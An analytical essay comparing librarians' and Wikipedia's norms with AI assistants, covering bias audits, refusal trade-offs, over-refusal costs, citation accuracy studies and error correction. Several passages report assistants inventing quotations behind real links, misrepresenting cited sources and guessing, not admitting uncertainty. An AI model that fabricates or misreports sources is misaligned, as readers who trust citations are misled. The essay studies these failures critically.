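Promises of confidentiality are weakest when the authorities ask for the records. Ball and Oppenheim (2005) surveyed 100 librarians and 114 students for *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues*. They asked whether a library should obey a police request for the details of someone who had borrowed a book found at the scene of a minor crime. Of the librarians, 55% thought it should, and about a third would have protected the borrower. An institution whose staff are so divided can't guarantee much, and a company under a court order may have no choice at all, but neither can hand over a conversation it hasn't kept.

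The principle that librarians' own attitudes should not affect reference service is more popular, and a large majority of the librarians in the survey agreed with it. One said she would be unwilling to provide information on abortion herself and would ask a colleague to take over. That arrangement respects the librarian's conscience and still gets the reader an answer. An assistant has no colleague with different views who can take over. If its developer trains it to avoid the subject, it will avoid it with every user, so the case for keeping personal convictions out of factual answers is stronger for the developer than for any single librarian.

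By long convention, a reference librarian will find a statute or a medical article and explain how to use it, but won't tell people whether they have a case or which treatment to choose. Librarians aren't trained or licensed to give that advice, and they know only what the person has told them. They have also worried about being sued. In *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, the introduction to a journal issue with articles on legal and medical reference, Hauptman (1991) listed malpractice suits among the topics that would matter in the coming decade.

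Assistants fit this convention badly, because people use them for the explanation that a librarian leaves to a professional. Leaving people to interpret things alone also causes problems. One of Taylor's librarians served chemists and engineers who received several papers with conflicting measurements of the same property. The library hoped they would compare the methods and decide which figure to trust, but the librarian estimated that about 1% did. Others took the number at the top of the pile, averaged all the numbers, or chose the one closest to their own. A worried patient with three articles about a drug is unlikely to do better than these trained chemists.

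So an assistant probably should explain what a court ruling or a test result means, provided it does so accurately. A librarian's lack of training is a poor reason to restrict a system that knows the material. A much better reason for restraint is the lack of information about the person, which limits assistants just as much. An assistant can explain what a high reading on a blood test generally indicates, but the right treatment may depend on an examination that nobody has carried out. It can ask about symptoms and other medicines, which a librarian would hesitate to do. But when the answer depends on something the reader can't supply, it should still refer them elsewhere, as a librarian would.

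### Testing reference answers

To find out how accurate librarians were, researchers began to test them without telling them. In an unobtrusive test, a researcher phones or visits a library as an ordinary member of the public and asks a question they already know the answer to. The staff behave as they normally would, which they might not do with an observer at the desk. Terence Crowley and Thomas Childers published early tests of this kind in 1971, and others followed in public and academic libraries. The tests repeatedly found that librarians answered about 50% to 60% of questions correctly. This became known as the "55 percent rule", the name Peter Hernon and Charles McClure gave it in 1986.

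The figure alarmed the profession, but it says less about ordinary service than it appears to. A researcher who wants to compare libraries has no use for a question that every library gets right, or one that every library gets wrong. If a share p of libraries answer a question correctly, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. Questions that separate good libraries from bad ones are therefore likely to produce an average near the middle, however good the libraries are. Real questions at a desk include many easier ones. Suppose that 70% of them are easy and librarians get 95% of those right, that 25% are of test difficulty and they get 55% right, and that 5% are very hard and they get 20% right. Overall accuracy is then

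0.70 · 0.95 + 0.25 · 0.55 + 0.05 · 0.20 ≈ 81%

The same staff would score 55% on the researcher's test. A low score still means people with moderately difficult questions get many wrong answers, usually without knowing it. But neither a library's score nor a model's score on a difficult benchmark measures the share of everyday questions it answers correctly.

Unobtrusive tests can also show whether librarians treat people equally. In 2006 Pnina Shachaf and Sarah Horowitz sent libraries email questions that differed in the sender's name. Librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to messages signed with African American or Arab-sounding names than to those with names that suggested a white Christian or Jewish sender, according to *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026). A 2021 test of 24 academic libraries in England had a similar result, and a Black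 African persona received the worst service. A 2023 study of American libraries found largely equal treatment, but the earlier results show that the code's promise of unbiased answers to everyone was not enough to secure them.

### Auditing models as librarians

Haining Wang, a researcher at Indiana University, led two audits of language models on the same question. In both, the researchers generated emails to a library, signed them with invented names, and told each model that it was a "helpful, respectful, and honest librarian" at a particular institution. They drew first names from American birth records and surnames from the census to balance the senders across two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The questions for academic libraries were about a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name, and a city's population in 1963 and 1993. The second audit added public libraries,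 with requests for help scanning a form, uploading a résumé and recovering an email password.

The researchers then trained classifiers, simple statistical programs, to guess the sender's group from the words in the model's reply. If a model writes the same way to everyone, the classifiers should do no better than chance, which is 50% for sex and about 17% for race or ethnicity.

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
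| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B |
| Libraries | Academic | Academic and public |
| Replies | 14,476 | 15,000 |
| Race or ethnicity | One faint signal, in Llama 3.1 | No significant signal |
| Sex | A signal in Llama 3.1 only | A signal in Llama 3.1 only, at academic libraries |
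| Sender's role | Signals in all six models | Not tested |

The signal for sex came from a single word, "Dear". At academic libraries, Llama 3.1 began with it in about 66% of its replies to women and 48% of its replies to men. The faint signal for race in 2025 was a guess rate of 18.6%, and no single word accounted for it. That signal disappeared in the second audit, which used a smaller vocabulary. The academic part of the second audit is probably a new analysis of the same replies, since the average reply lengths match the earlier ones for all three models. It should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

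These are good results as far as they go, but the method can miss serious differences. Wang, Clark and Peña call it a first screen and stress that it measures word choice only, so it would not register a wrong population figure or a worse recommendation. It is also insensitive to rare mistreatment. If a word occurs in a share a of the replies to women and a share b of the replies to men, a classifier that relies on that word alone can be right at most

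½ + ½ · |a − b|

of the time. For Llama's "Dear", that is 59%. Now imagine a model that is rude in 5% of its replies to women and never to men. The best possible score from the rudeness alone would be 52.5%. In the 2025 audit, one of the classifiers beat chance by 2.3 points on Llama's replies, and the researchers could not distinguish this from luck. People who had been insulted would take a different view of its importance. The human audits measured completeness and courtesy directly, so the two kinds of result can't show that models are fairer than librarians.

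Names are only one cue people give about themselves. Wang, Clark and Peña cite work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models spoke well of African Americans when asked about them, but associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Every email in the library audits was in standard English. The audits also used models well behind current ones, and each conversation consisted of one email and one reply. An unfair reference interview would begin with a model asking some people more helpful questions than others, and we don't know from these audits whether models do this.

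The result for the sender's role is harder to judge. Each email ended with a label such as "Undergraduate student" or "Outside user", and all six models adjusted their replies to it. The classifiers identified the role from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies about half the time, against 17% by chance. Models tended to write "research" more often to faculty and outside users than to undergraduates, and several varied their greetings. Wang and colleagues interpret this as professional tact. Some of it surely is, since a professor and a first-year student may need different answers to the same question. But they also cite Shachaf and Horowitz's finding that human librarians gave faculty and enrolled students more attentive service than alumni or outsiders, and they count that as a disparity. Whether the models' adjustments are tact or favouritism depends on whether outsiders got equally good answers,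 which the audit did not check.

### Hauptman's experiment

In the mid-1970s Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, visited six public and seven academic libraries and asked for information on making a bomb. *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) reports that he tried to look like a person of questionable character and made sure each time that a reference librarian took the request. *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts* (Holt, 2003) recounts that the librarians mostly helped without asking many questions, though not always effectively. Hauptman was appalled and argued in 1976 that librarians' responsibility for the safety of the community outweighs a person's right to seek information.

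Later experiments had similar outcomes. Ball and Oppenheim describe one from 1989, in which a researcher asked librarians for material about preparing an illegal drug. The responses varied, but no librarian flatly refused. In Slovenia in 2001, researchers asked public libraries for material on suicide and other disturbing subjects. The librarians were not shocked, and did not seem to recognize that they faced an ethical dilemma.

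Most librarians who have thought about the dilemma still side with the reader. They appeal to their code's commitment to intellectual freedom, the principle that people may read and inquire without anyone's approval. In Ball and Oppenheim's survey, 76% of the librarians opposed withholding a book on fighting techniques from a violent-looking person who hinted at using it on somebody, and only 12% supported it. Two thirds would order a diet book that reviewers considered harmful, and one librarian suggested telling readers about the experts' reservations. Librarians may be braver in a questionnaire than at work, however. Only 6% approved of special treatment for some readers, but one respondent could not believe that any librarian didn't fast-track requests from friends.

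The principle has a practical justification as well as a moral one, because librarians are poor judges of who is dangerous. Hauptman had to play a suspicious character, and a librarian who refused him for seeming suspicious would also refuse people who merely looked poor, ill or foreign. The audits of names suggest which readers would be suspected most. A rule against judging the reader protects many harmless people but occasionally helps a harmful one.

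### Why an assistant might refuse what a library would lend

A library supplies documents that already exist and that a publisher usually decided to print. The reader still has to find the relevant passage, understand it and adapt it to the case at hand. A model can do all of that. It can combine scattered facts, explain the hard parts, and suggest what went wrong when the first attempt fails. These abilities make a good reference interview valuable, but finding out what somebody is trying to do and fitting the answer to it also helps people with bad intentions.

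The difference can be made more exact. Let q be the share of people who send a certain request in order to do harm, u the amount by which an answer raises such a person's chance of success, H the size of the harm, and B the benefit of an answer to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) · B > q · u · H

Suppose one person in 10,000 means harm, and the harm is a million times as great as the benefit to an honest reader. If a library book raises that person's chance of succeeding by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm per request is a tenth of the benefit, and the library should lend the book. If an assistant that explains, adapts and corrects raises the chance by five points, the expected harm is five times the benefit, and the assistant should refuse. The subject and the readers are the same in both cases, and only u, the increase in the chance of success,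 differs. A developer can estimate u by asking how much the assistant adds to what anyone could find and use without it.

For ordinary harms, the vast scale at which models answer matters less than people often think, because more requests multiply the benefits and the harms alike. Scale does matter for a harm so great that it must not happen even once. If each request carries a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a librarian who handles 20 of them in a career can ignore the risk, but for an assistant that handles ten million, the chance is about 1%. This supports absolute refusals for a few subjects, such as weapons capable of mass killing, where the possible loss far outweighs any benefit to a curious reader.

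Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group, since it usually can't verify who is asking. It should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. It may take on others even if many of the senders have bad motives, because little harm could result. This resembles the librarian's refusal to judge people by their appearance, except that the librarian supplies the book whatever the reader's character, while Claude decides whether to help by judging the request.

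### What refusals cost readers

Refusing too often does harm that usually goes unnoticed. A nurse may need to know which doses are dangerous, and a parent may need to know whether something their child swallowed is poisonous. Novelists, historians and crime victims all ask about terrible things for good reasons. If an assistant helps a criminal, there may be a news story and a lawsuit, but if it turns away a thousand nurses, each of them just looks elsewhere, and nobody adds up the lost time or the mistakes. A company that responds only to the complaints it hears will therefore tend to make its assistant refuse too often.

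An assistant's refusal is also harder to get around than a librarian's. A person whom one librarian turns away can ask another, who may well decide differently. A company's refusal applies to all its users at once, and if several companies train their models on similar principles, changing assistants may not help. In this respect, a refusal is closer to removing a book from every branch than to one librarian's hesitation. In Ball and Oppenheim's survey, 87% of the librarians said they would not remove a book in response to readers' demands, and the company that sets an assistant's limits should be at least as reluctant to give way to people who find a subject offensive.

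Age is a harder case. About 10% of the librarians and 13% of the students would withhold information on contraception or drugs because of a reader's age. A librarian can see roughly how old somebody is, but an assistant often has to guess from the way a person writes, and it could treat adults with limited literacy as children. One librarian in the survey said a manager had disciplined them for lending an adult with Down's syndrome a harmless book about skin. Simplifying an explanation for a reader who seems to need it is good reference work, but silently leaving out facts for the same reason repeats the manager's mistake.

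Most sensitive requests allow for responses between a full answer and a refusal. An assistant can explain how a poison affects the body and what to do in an emergency without helping anyone to make it. It can discuss a crime in enough depth for a novel while leaving out details that only a criminal would need. Asking the reader's purpose helps the assistant choose among such answers. However, a stated purpose is weak evidence when a lie would give someone access to something dangerous, and people with innocent questions may resent having to justify themselves. RUSA's instruction to avoid expressing judgement on sensitive topics is useful here, because an assistant can decline part of a request without lecturing the reader about their motives.

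The assistant should also make clear that it is declining. An answer that omits the dangerous part but reads as if it were complete misleads everybody, including the nurse, who may rely on it. RUSA's 2023 guidelines have librarians explain when a question is beyond what they can do and help the person find the right institution, and an assistant can do the same. The referral also has to work. In Owens and Brooks's sample, one user who wrote outside opening hours was reasonably referred to a librarian's email address but left the lowest rating. Another was correctly referred to the campus bookstore, but nobody there answered the phone and the voicemail was full. An assistant that refers a parent to a poison helpline needs to give the number for the right country and check whether anyone answers it at night.

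## Showing where a claim comes from

A parent can test a poison helpline's number by dialling it. Few claims are so easy to test, and a reader who can't test a claim has to decide whether to trust the person who made it. This is hard on Wikipedia, where readers seldom know who wrote a sentence. A toxicologist or a teenager could have written an article on a poison. Wikipedia's editors have dealt with this problem by making the writer's identity matter as little as possible.

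### Verifiability and the ban on original research

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that everything in an article comes from a reliable, published source. Quotations and any material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation, which is a note attached to the sentence itself. Editors can't add a fact that no one has published, even if they are certain of it. Wikipedia's WikiFundi verifiability page, an older copy of the policy, also includes the rule that Wikipedia does not publish original research. Editors may not report their own findings or combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains, though they may do simple arithmetic.

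The two rules depend on each other, because a new finding has no published source for a reader to check. Together they move the reader's trust from the writer to the source. The toxicologist can't win an argument by mentioning a doctorate and has to cite a paper. If the teenager cites the same paper accurately, the sentence is just as good. The reader only needs to know that the source exists, supports the sentence, and is reliable. A verifiable sentence can still be false, for example when it accurately reports a textbook's mistake.

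The rules suit assistants well, because nobody vouches for a new sentence that a model writes. How much the rules help depends on how an assistant connects its sentences to sources.

### Recall, retrieval and tracing

When a model answers from recall, it uses only what training has left in its weights. This takes the least computation, but it gives the reader no evidence. A reader can ask for a source, but without a search the model produces the reference the same way it produced the claim, as likely text. Whether people get recalled answers depends a good deal on which company's model they use. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave several models the same 1,000 requests. GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

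With retrieval, the model writes search queries, receives a list of pages, and links to some of them in its answer. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants. ChatGPT's searches found about 43 pages per request, and its answers cited 13% of them. A working link gives the reader a page to check, but it doesn't prove that the model got the claim from that page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026) cites an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a retrieval system and found that it can add a citation to a statement whether or not the statement came from the cited passage.

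For the reader, whether the cited page supports the claim matters more than whether the model learned the claim there. A Wikipedia editor can likewise remember a fact and then cite a book that confirms it, and readers can still verify the sentence. Retrieval takes time and money, and it doesn't always improve the answer. On the requests for which each model chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3's score for factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

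Tracing works backwards from a finished answer to the training texts behind it. The usual method, influence functions, estimates how much likelier an answer y to a request x would have become if the developer had given a training text z slightly more weight:

influence of z = ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

The first factor is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make the answer more likely, and the last is the direction in which training on z changes them. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from where training left them, so dividing by it accounts for how strongly the rest of the corpus counteracts that change. A text has a high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

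H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, that makes 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need the weights and the training text, which the companies behind the leading assistants keep private. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi note that someone with this access can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors. In his 2026 talk, Shalizi illustrates this with a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, which led him to a passage in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

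A text can influence an answer without supporting it. In the earlier example of market days, the smoothed estimate gave Saturday a 75% chance for a village whose market is on Tuesday. Deleting one of the 90 sentences about the town's Saturday market would lower that figure by only 0.2 percentage points, but deleting all 90 would lower it to zero. A developer could learn from this that the answer came from text about the wrong place, and it would also help an author who wanted credit. But a reader who asked for a source would get 90 sentences about the town, which don't support the claim about the village.

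### Two measures and a short answer

Two numbers describe how well an answer cites its sources:

citation coverage = claims with a citation / all claims

citation support = claims that their citation supports / claims with a citation

Imagine that somebody asks an assistant about the lake whose fish died out, and it answers:

> The fish died out in 2019 [1]. Fertiliser from farms fed a bloom of algae [2], which used up the oxygen in the water [2]. The lake has also warmed by two degrees since 1990 [3]. The factory denies dumping waste. The council now tests the water every month [1].

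A reader who opened all three sources might find this:

| Claim | Citation | What the source contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fish died out in 2019 | 1 | The same date |
| Fertiliser fed the algae | 2 | The same explanation |
| The algae used up the oxygen | 2 | The same explanation |
| The lake has warmed by two degrees | 3 | Two degrees, but only in the shallows in summer |
| The factory denies dumping | None | – |
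| The council tests the water every month | 1 | Nothing about testing |

Five of the six claims have a citation, so coverage is 5/6, or 83%. The citations support three of those five, so support is 3/5, or 60%. Multiplying the two gives 50%, the share of all claims a reader could confirm by following the citations.

A company that reported only one of these numbers could improve it without improving the answer. If the assistant dropped its two bad citations, support would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to 50%. If it attached an irrelevant link to the claim about the factory, coverage would rise to 100% and support would fall to 50%. The product of the two stays at 50% in both cases, so it is the best single figure, but it doesn't measure whether the sources are good.

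### What the broadcasters found

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

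The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for sourcing problems would be about 18% instead of 31%. Gemini often wrote "according to" a broadcaster and then linked to a different source or gave no link. The EBU suspects that the request to use the broadcaster's reporting may have prompted this, so ordinary users may have seen less of it.

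Some of the inventions came with real links. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations and cited BBC articles for them. The journalists couldn't find two of the quotations in any source, and the third was a rewording of what the union's leader had said. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the text.

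The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since their journalists were judging how assistants treated their employers' work, and Canada's public broadcaster was suing OpenAI over copyright. But anyone can confirm many of the faults by opening the link. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's share of the test, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% about six months earlier, although the two rounds used somewhat different methods.

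The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. OpenAI researchers whom the EBU report quotes blame the way developers train and test models, which rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing with a probability p of being right pays only when

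p − (1 − p) · k > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. An editor who would rather leave a gap than print something made up is in effect using a high k. A company can also choose a high k, but its assistant will then leave more questions unanswered, which some users will dislike.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a statement by the German broadcaster DW, says that the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still relied on the 2025 figures, which come from models that are now several generations old.

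### Newer measurements

The closest thing to a repeat in 2026 had a different design. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, written from same-day BBC reports in six languages over two weeks in February. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and the average was 88%. In a separate comparison, models without search scored 51–61%; guessing among the five options would give 20%.

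These scores are much better than the broadcasters' findings might suggest, but the test was also easier because the right answer was always among the options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Accuracy fell further below its usual level when questions contained a false premise. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored 19–70% when a fact in the question was subtly altered, and the model most often misled accepted the false fact 64% of the time.

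Models that cited sources more often weren't more accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. In more than 70% of the errors, the search had found nothing useful or the wrong page. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%. An answer like this can cite its source correctly and still be wrong about what the reader asked.

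Wholly invented links have become rare, at 1–2% of citations according to Amani and colleagues. The connection between the link and the claim is less reliable. Depending on the assistant, only 30–46% of all claims had support in the citation right after them, a figure that corresponds to the 50% in the lake example. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support in pages that the search found but the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the search returned. These claims scored lowest for factual accuracy, though they aren't necessarily all false.

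If a claim is supported by a page the assistant didn't cite, the assistant could fix the problem by adding the link. Claims with no support at all are more worrying. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* summarises a 2025 study that found about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources the model cited.

### Faithful to the wrong source, or unfaithful to the right one

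Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied how a working link can still mislead. They put 11,200 questions from specialist internet forums to ten models, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had another model judge 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of them, the citing sentence badly distorted the page or had no basis in it. In 27.1%, the source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. The counts suggest that these two faults are roughly independent. If so, only about half the citations were both faithful and suitable.

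Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misreported its sources in 42% of citations. Claude Haiku misreported its sources in 12% of citations but chose unsuitable ones 30% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages, and a page that had changed or loaded badly might make an accurate citation look wrong. Still, a test that checked only whether sources supported the claims would have ranked Claude Haiku first and would not have shown how often it cited blogs.

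Most failures of fidelity in this study were complete, but small distortions are harder for a reader to notice. In the EBU study, ChatGPT told a Spanish broadcaster that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the word in the source was "preparation". A reader who skimmed the source would probably have accepted ChatGPT's version.

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, even when every sentence in it is accurate. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, gave a model a fixed set of arguments for and against a proposal and counted how often it added arguments that were not in the set or omitted ones that were. Readers can use citations to catch added arguments but not omitted ones, because an omitted argument leaves no sentence to check. Someone has to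 compare the whole answer with the whole source, judging how much weight each argument deserves as well as whether the source supports each claim. Chang and colleagues trained classifiers that detected both kinds of error well, though only where the full list of arguments was known in advance.

### Readers who don't click

Being able to check a claim's source protects readers only if someone does so. According to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Checking every citation would be a lot of work. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, collected 151,872 answers about American elections with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer.

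Citations may even do harm when readers don't check them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in an answer depended on the news organisations it named. If people trust an answer because it names the BBC, and don't look at what the BBC published, they could trust an invented claim for the same reason. In a BBC survey that the EBU report cites, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

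Most Wikipedia readers don't check the notes either, but they benefit from the few who do, because everyone reads the same article. If one reader in 1,000 checks a particular citation, the chance that somebody checks it among N readers is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of checking a footnote, the chance that at least one reader checks it is more than 99.99% for an article with 10,000 readers, but only 0.1% for an assistant's answer with one reader. Wikipedia's footnotes work because many readers can check them, so an assistant that adds footnotes to its answers does not get the same scrutiny.

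A company can help protect people who never click on citations by checking the citations before it sends an answer. Researchers already use models to compare each claim with the cited page, and in the study by Amani and colleagues the models' judgements agreed with human ones 93% of the time. An assistant could run the same check and delete or reword any claim that fails. This would make answers slower and more expensive, and it would miss some errors.

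Giving people only the sources is not clearly safer than giving them an answer. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, using false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A list of links leaves readers to work out which ones are propaganda, and a good assistant can help them do that.

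### Synthesis that users want

Taken literally, the ban on original research would rule out much of what people use assistants for. Someone may want to compare two pension plans that no journalist has compared, or to know whether five studies of a drug agree. The ban would also have ruled out the new mathematics of 2026.

Wikipedia needs its ban on original research because readers can't tell whether an anonymous editor is competent to draw a new conclusion. But readers can check some conclusions without knowing anything about the author. They can check a comparison of two pension plans if the assistant cites the fees and shows the arithmetic, and proof-checking software can verify a proof. An assistant can draw new conclusions of this kind and still serve the ban's purpose if it cites the facts it starts from and shows its steps.

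Other conclusions depend on judgement. Suppose one source reports that farms round the lake doubled their use of fertiliser after 2010, and another that the fish died out in 2019. A Wikipedia editor could not combine them to claim that fertiliser killed the fish, but an assistant may reasonably suggest it if it says that the connection is its own inference. Otherwise, links to the two sources would make a guess look like a published finding. This kind of amateur research is common in conversation and does little harm as long as people can recognise it.

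### What happens to the works behind the answers

Readers who get what they need from an answer have less reason to visit the pages it draws on. The *Financial Times*, cited in the EBU report, said that traffic from search had fallen by 25–30%, though AI answers may not account for all of that. Bridgman and Owen (2026) note in *AI News Audit*, a study of Canadian journalism, that the sources assistants cite affect which news organisations get traffic. If an answer uses a publisher's page without citing it, the publisher gets no credit and no visits from that answer.

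Some publishers respond by blocking assistants from their sites. The BBC restricts AI companies' access, which may be one reason why three of the six models tested by Suzgun and colleagues cited it in less than 1% of their answers, although every question came from a BBC article. The models usually found the facts elsewhere, often in sources that depend on somebody else's reporting. This works only while somebody still pays reporters to gather the facts.

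## Correcting errors after they have been published

A reader who opens a citation may find that the answer got its source wrong. The error stays in place unless someone reports it to an editor who can fix it. The editor decides whether the report is right and, if so, corrects the text. A careful institution also records the change and tells the people who read the old version, who would otherwise go on believing the mistake.

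### The correction chain in four institutions

| Step | Wikipedia | Edited encyclopedia | Newspaper | Dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices | Any reader | Staff, advisers or readers | Often the people in the story | Editors reading new citations, or readers |
| Someone reports it | Readers can skip this and edit | A letter to the publisher | A complaint to the newsroom | A letter to the editors |
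| An editor decides | Other volunteers keep or undo the edit | A staff editor consults a specialist | An editor asks the reporter | A lexicographer checks the citations |
| The text changes | At once | At the next update or printing | Online only | At the next revision |
| A record remains | Every dated version | Usually nothing public | A dated correction | The older editions |
| Readers hear of it | If they open the page history | Rarely | Through a printed or online notice | Rarely |

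Wikipedia corrects mistakes quickly once somebody notices them, but it can take a long time for anyone to notice. In 2005 its article on the journalist John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, falsely linked Seigenthaler to Kennedy's assassination, and the claim stood for about four months. Newspapers do the most to tell their readers about errors. A printed correction reaches many of the people who saw the mistake, because most subscribers who got Monday's paper also get Tuesday's.

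### *Nature*, Britannica and what counts as an error

In December 2005 the journal Nature published Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a comparison of science entries on the websites of Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The journal sent 50 pairs of entries to experts without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in Britannica, about three per entry. The entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had the most faults, with 19 in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica. These included minor faults, such as calling Mendeleev the 14th child in the family instead of the 13th.

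The reviewers did not consider how quickly each encyclopedia could be updated, which the information scientist Michael Twidale called Wikipedia's greatest strength. An encyclopedia can have few errors because its writers make few or because its editors fix them quickly, and counting errors on a single day doesn't show which is the case.

In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a full retraction from *Nature*. It complained that the reviewer of its 6,000-word article on lipids had seen only the 350-word introduction, and that *Nature* had combined pieces of two articles and presented them as one. It also objected that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer had marked "Crotone", the name of an Italian town, as a misspelling of "Crotona", but the official American list of place names also uses "Crotone". Other supposed errors were editorial choices, such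 as leaving a chemical equation out of an article for general readers.

Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It admitted that it had not checked its reviewers' work, but argued that their mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally because the reviewers did not know which one they were reading. It also said that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. If that means fewer than half of the 123, Britannica left at least 62 undisputed, or about 1.5 per entry.

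Both encyclopedias corrected entries as a result, even though they never agreed on the count. The quarrel also shows why an editor has to decide which corrections to accept, since an expert's error report may itself be false. A publisher that accepted every report would have misspelled Crotone. The online version of *Nature*'s article now has a dated note about Britannica's objections, so people who find it decades later learn that its results are disputed.

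### A letter about "racism"

In late May 2020 Kennedy Mitchum, a 22-year-old recent graduate, emailed Merriam-Webster about its entry for "racism". The first definition was a belief that race determines human traits and makes one race superior. According to DW's *US dictionary to revise definition of racism* (2020), Mitchum thought this too simple because it left out the systemic oppression of a group. An editor, Alex Chambers, agreed to a revision. In a reply quoted in The Western Journal's *Dictionary Definition of 'Racism' To Be Changed After Woman Complains*, Chambers affirmed that the dictionary should reflect usage, not promote a viewpoint, but had concluded that leaving out the systemic aspects "promotes a certain viewpoint in itself". GBH (2020) reported that this would be the entry's first update in decades.

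Merriam-Webster says that lobbying plays no part in its decisions, but the change it made after Mitchum's letter looks a little like successful lobbying. The change is easier to defend if the letter counts as a tip. Mitchum pointed out a use of the word that the entry did not cover well, and the editors could check whether people really used it that way. Editors should not add a meaning that nobody uses, however many people write to ask for it.

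The revision was soon misreported too. Snopes' *Did Merriam-Webster Update Its Definition of ‘Racism’* (2020) looked into a claim that the new entry would show only white people as racist. A public note with the old and new wording side by side would let anyone check such a claim quickly.

### Repairing an assistant

An assistant writes a new answer each time, so it has no stored entry for an editor to correct, and one person may report a mistake that the next person never sees. Many products have a button for reporting a bad answer, but the report goes privately to the company, and the person who sent it seldom hears what happened. Correcting one conversation doesn't fix the mistake in others, so the company's staff have to change the system that produces the answers, and every way of doing this misses some cases.

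The quickest repair is a filter that blocks any answer containing a particular name. People can get around the filter without meaning to, by misspelling the name or by asking about "the mayor's brother". The filter also blocks true answers, including those about other people with the same name.

Changing the system instructions is more precise. A company could add a line stating that a certain village holds its market on Tuesday, and the change would take effect within minutes. But the model has to process its instructions in every conversation, so a company can't add a million such lines. The new line also doesn't correct the error in other products built on the same model, whose developers write their own instructions.

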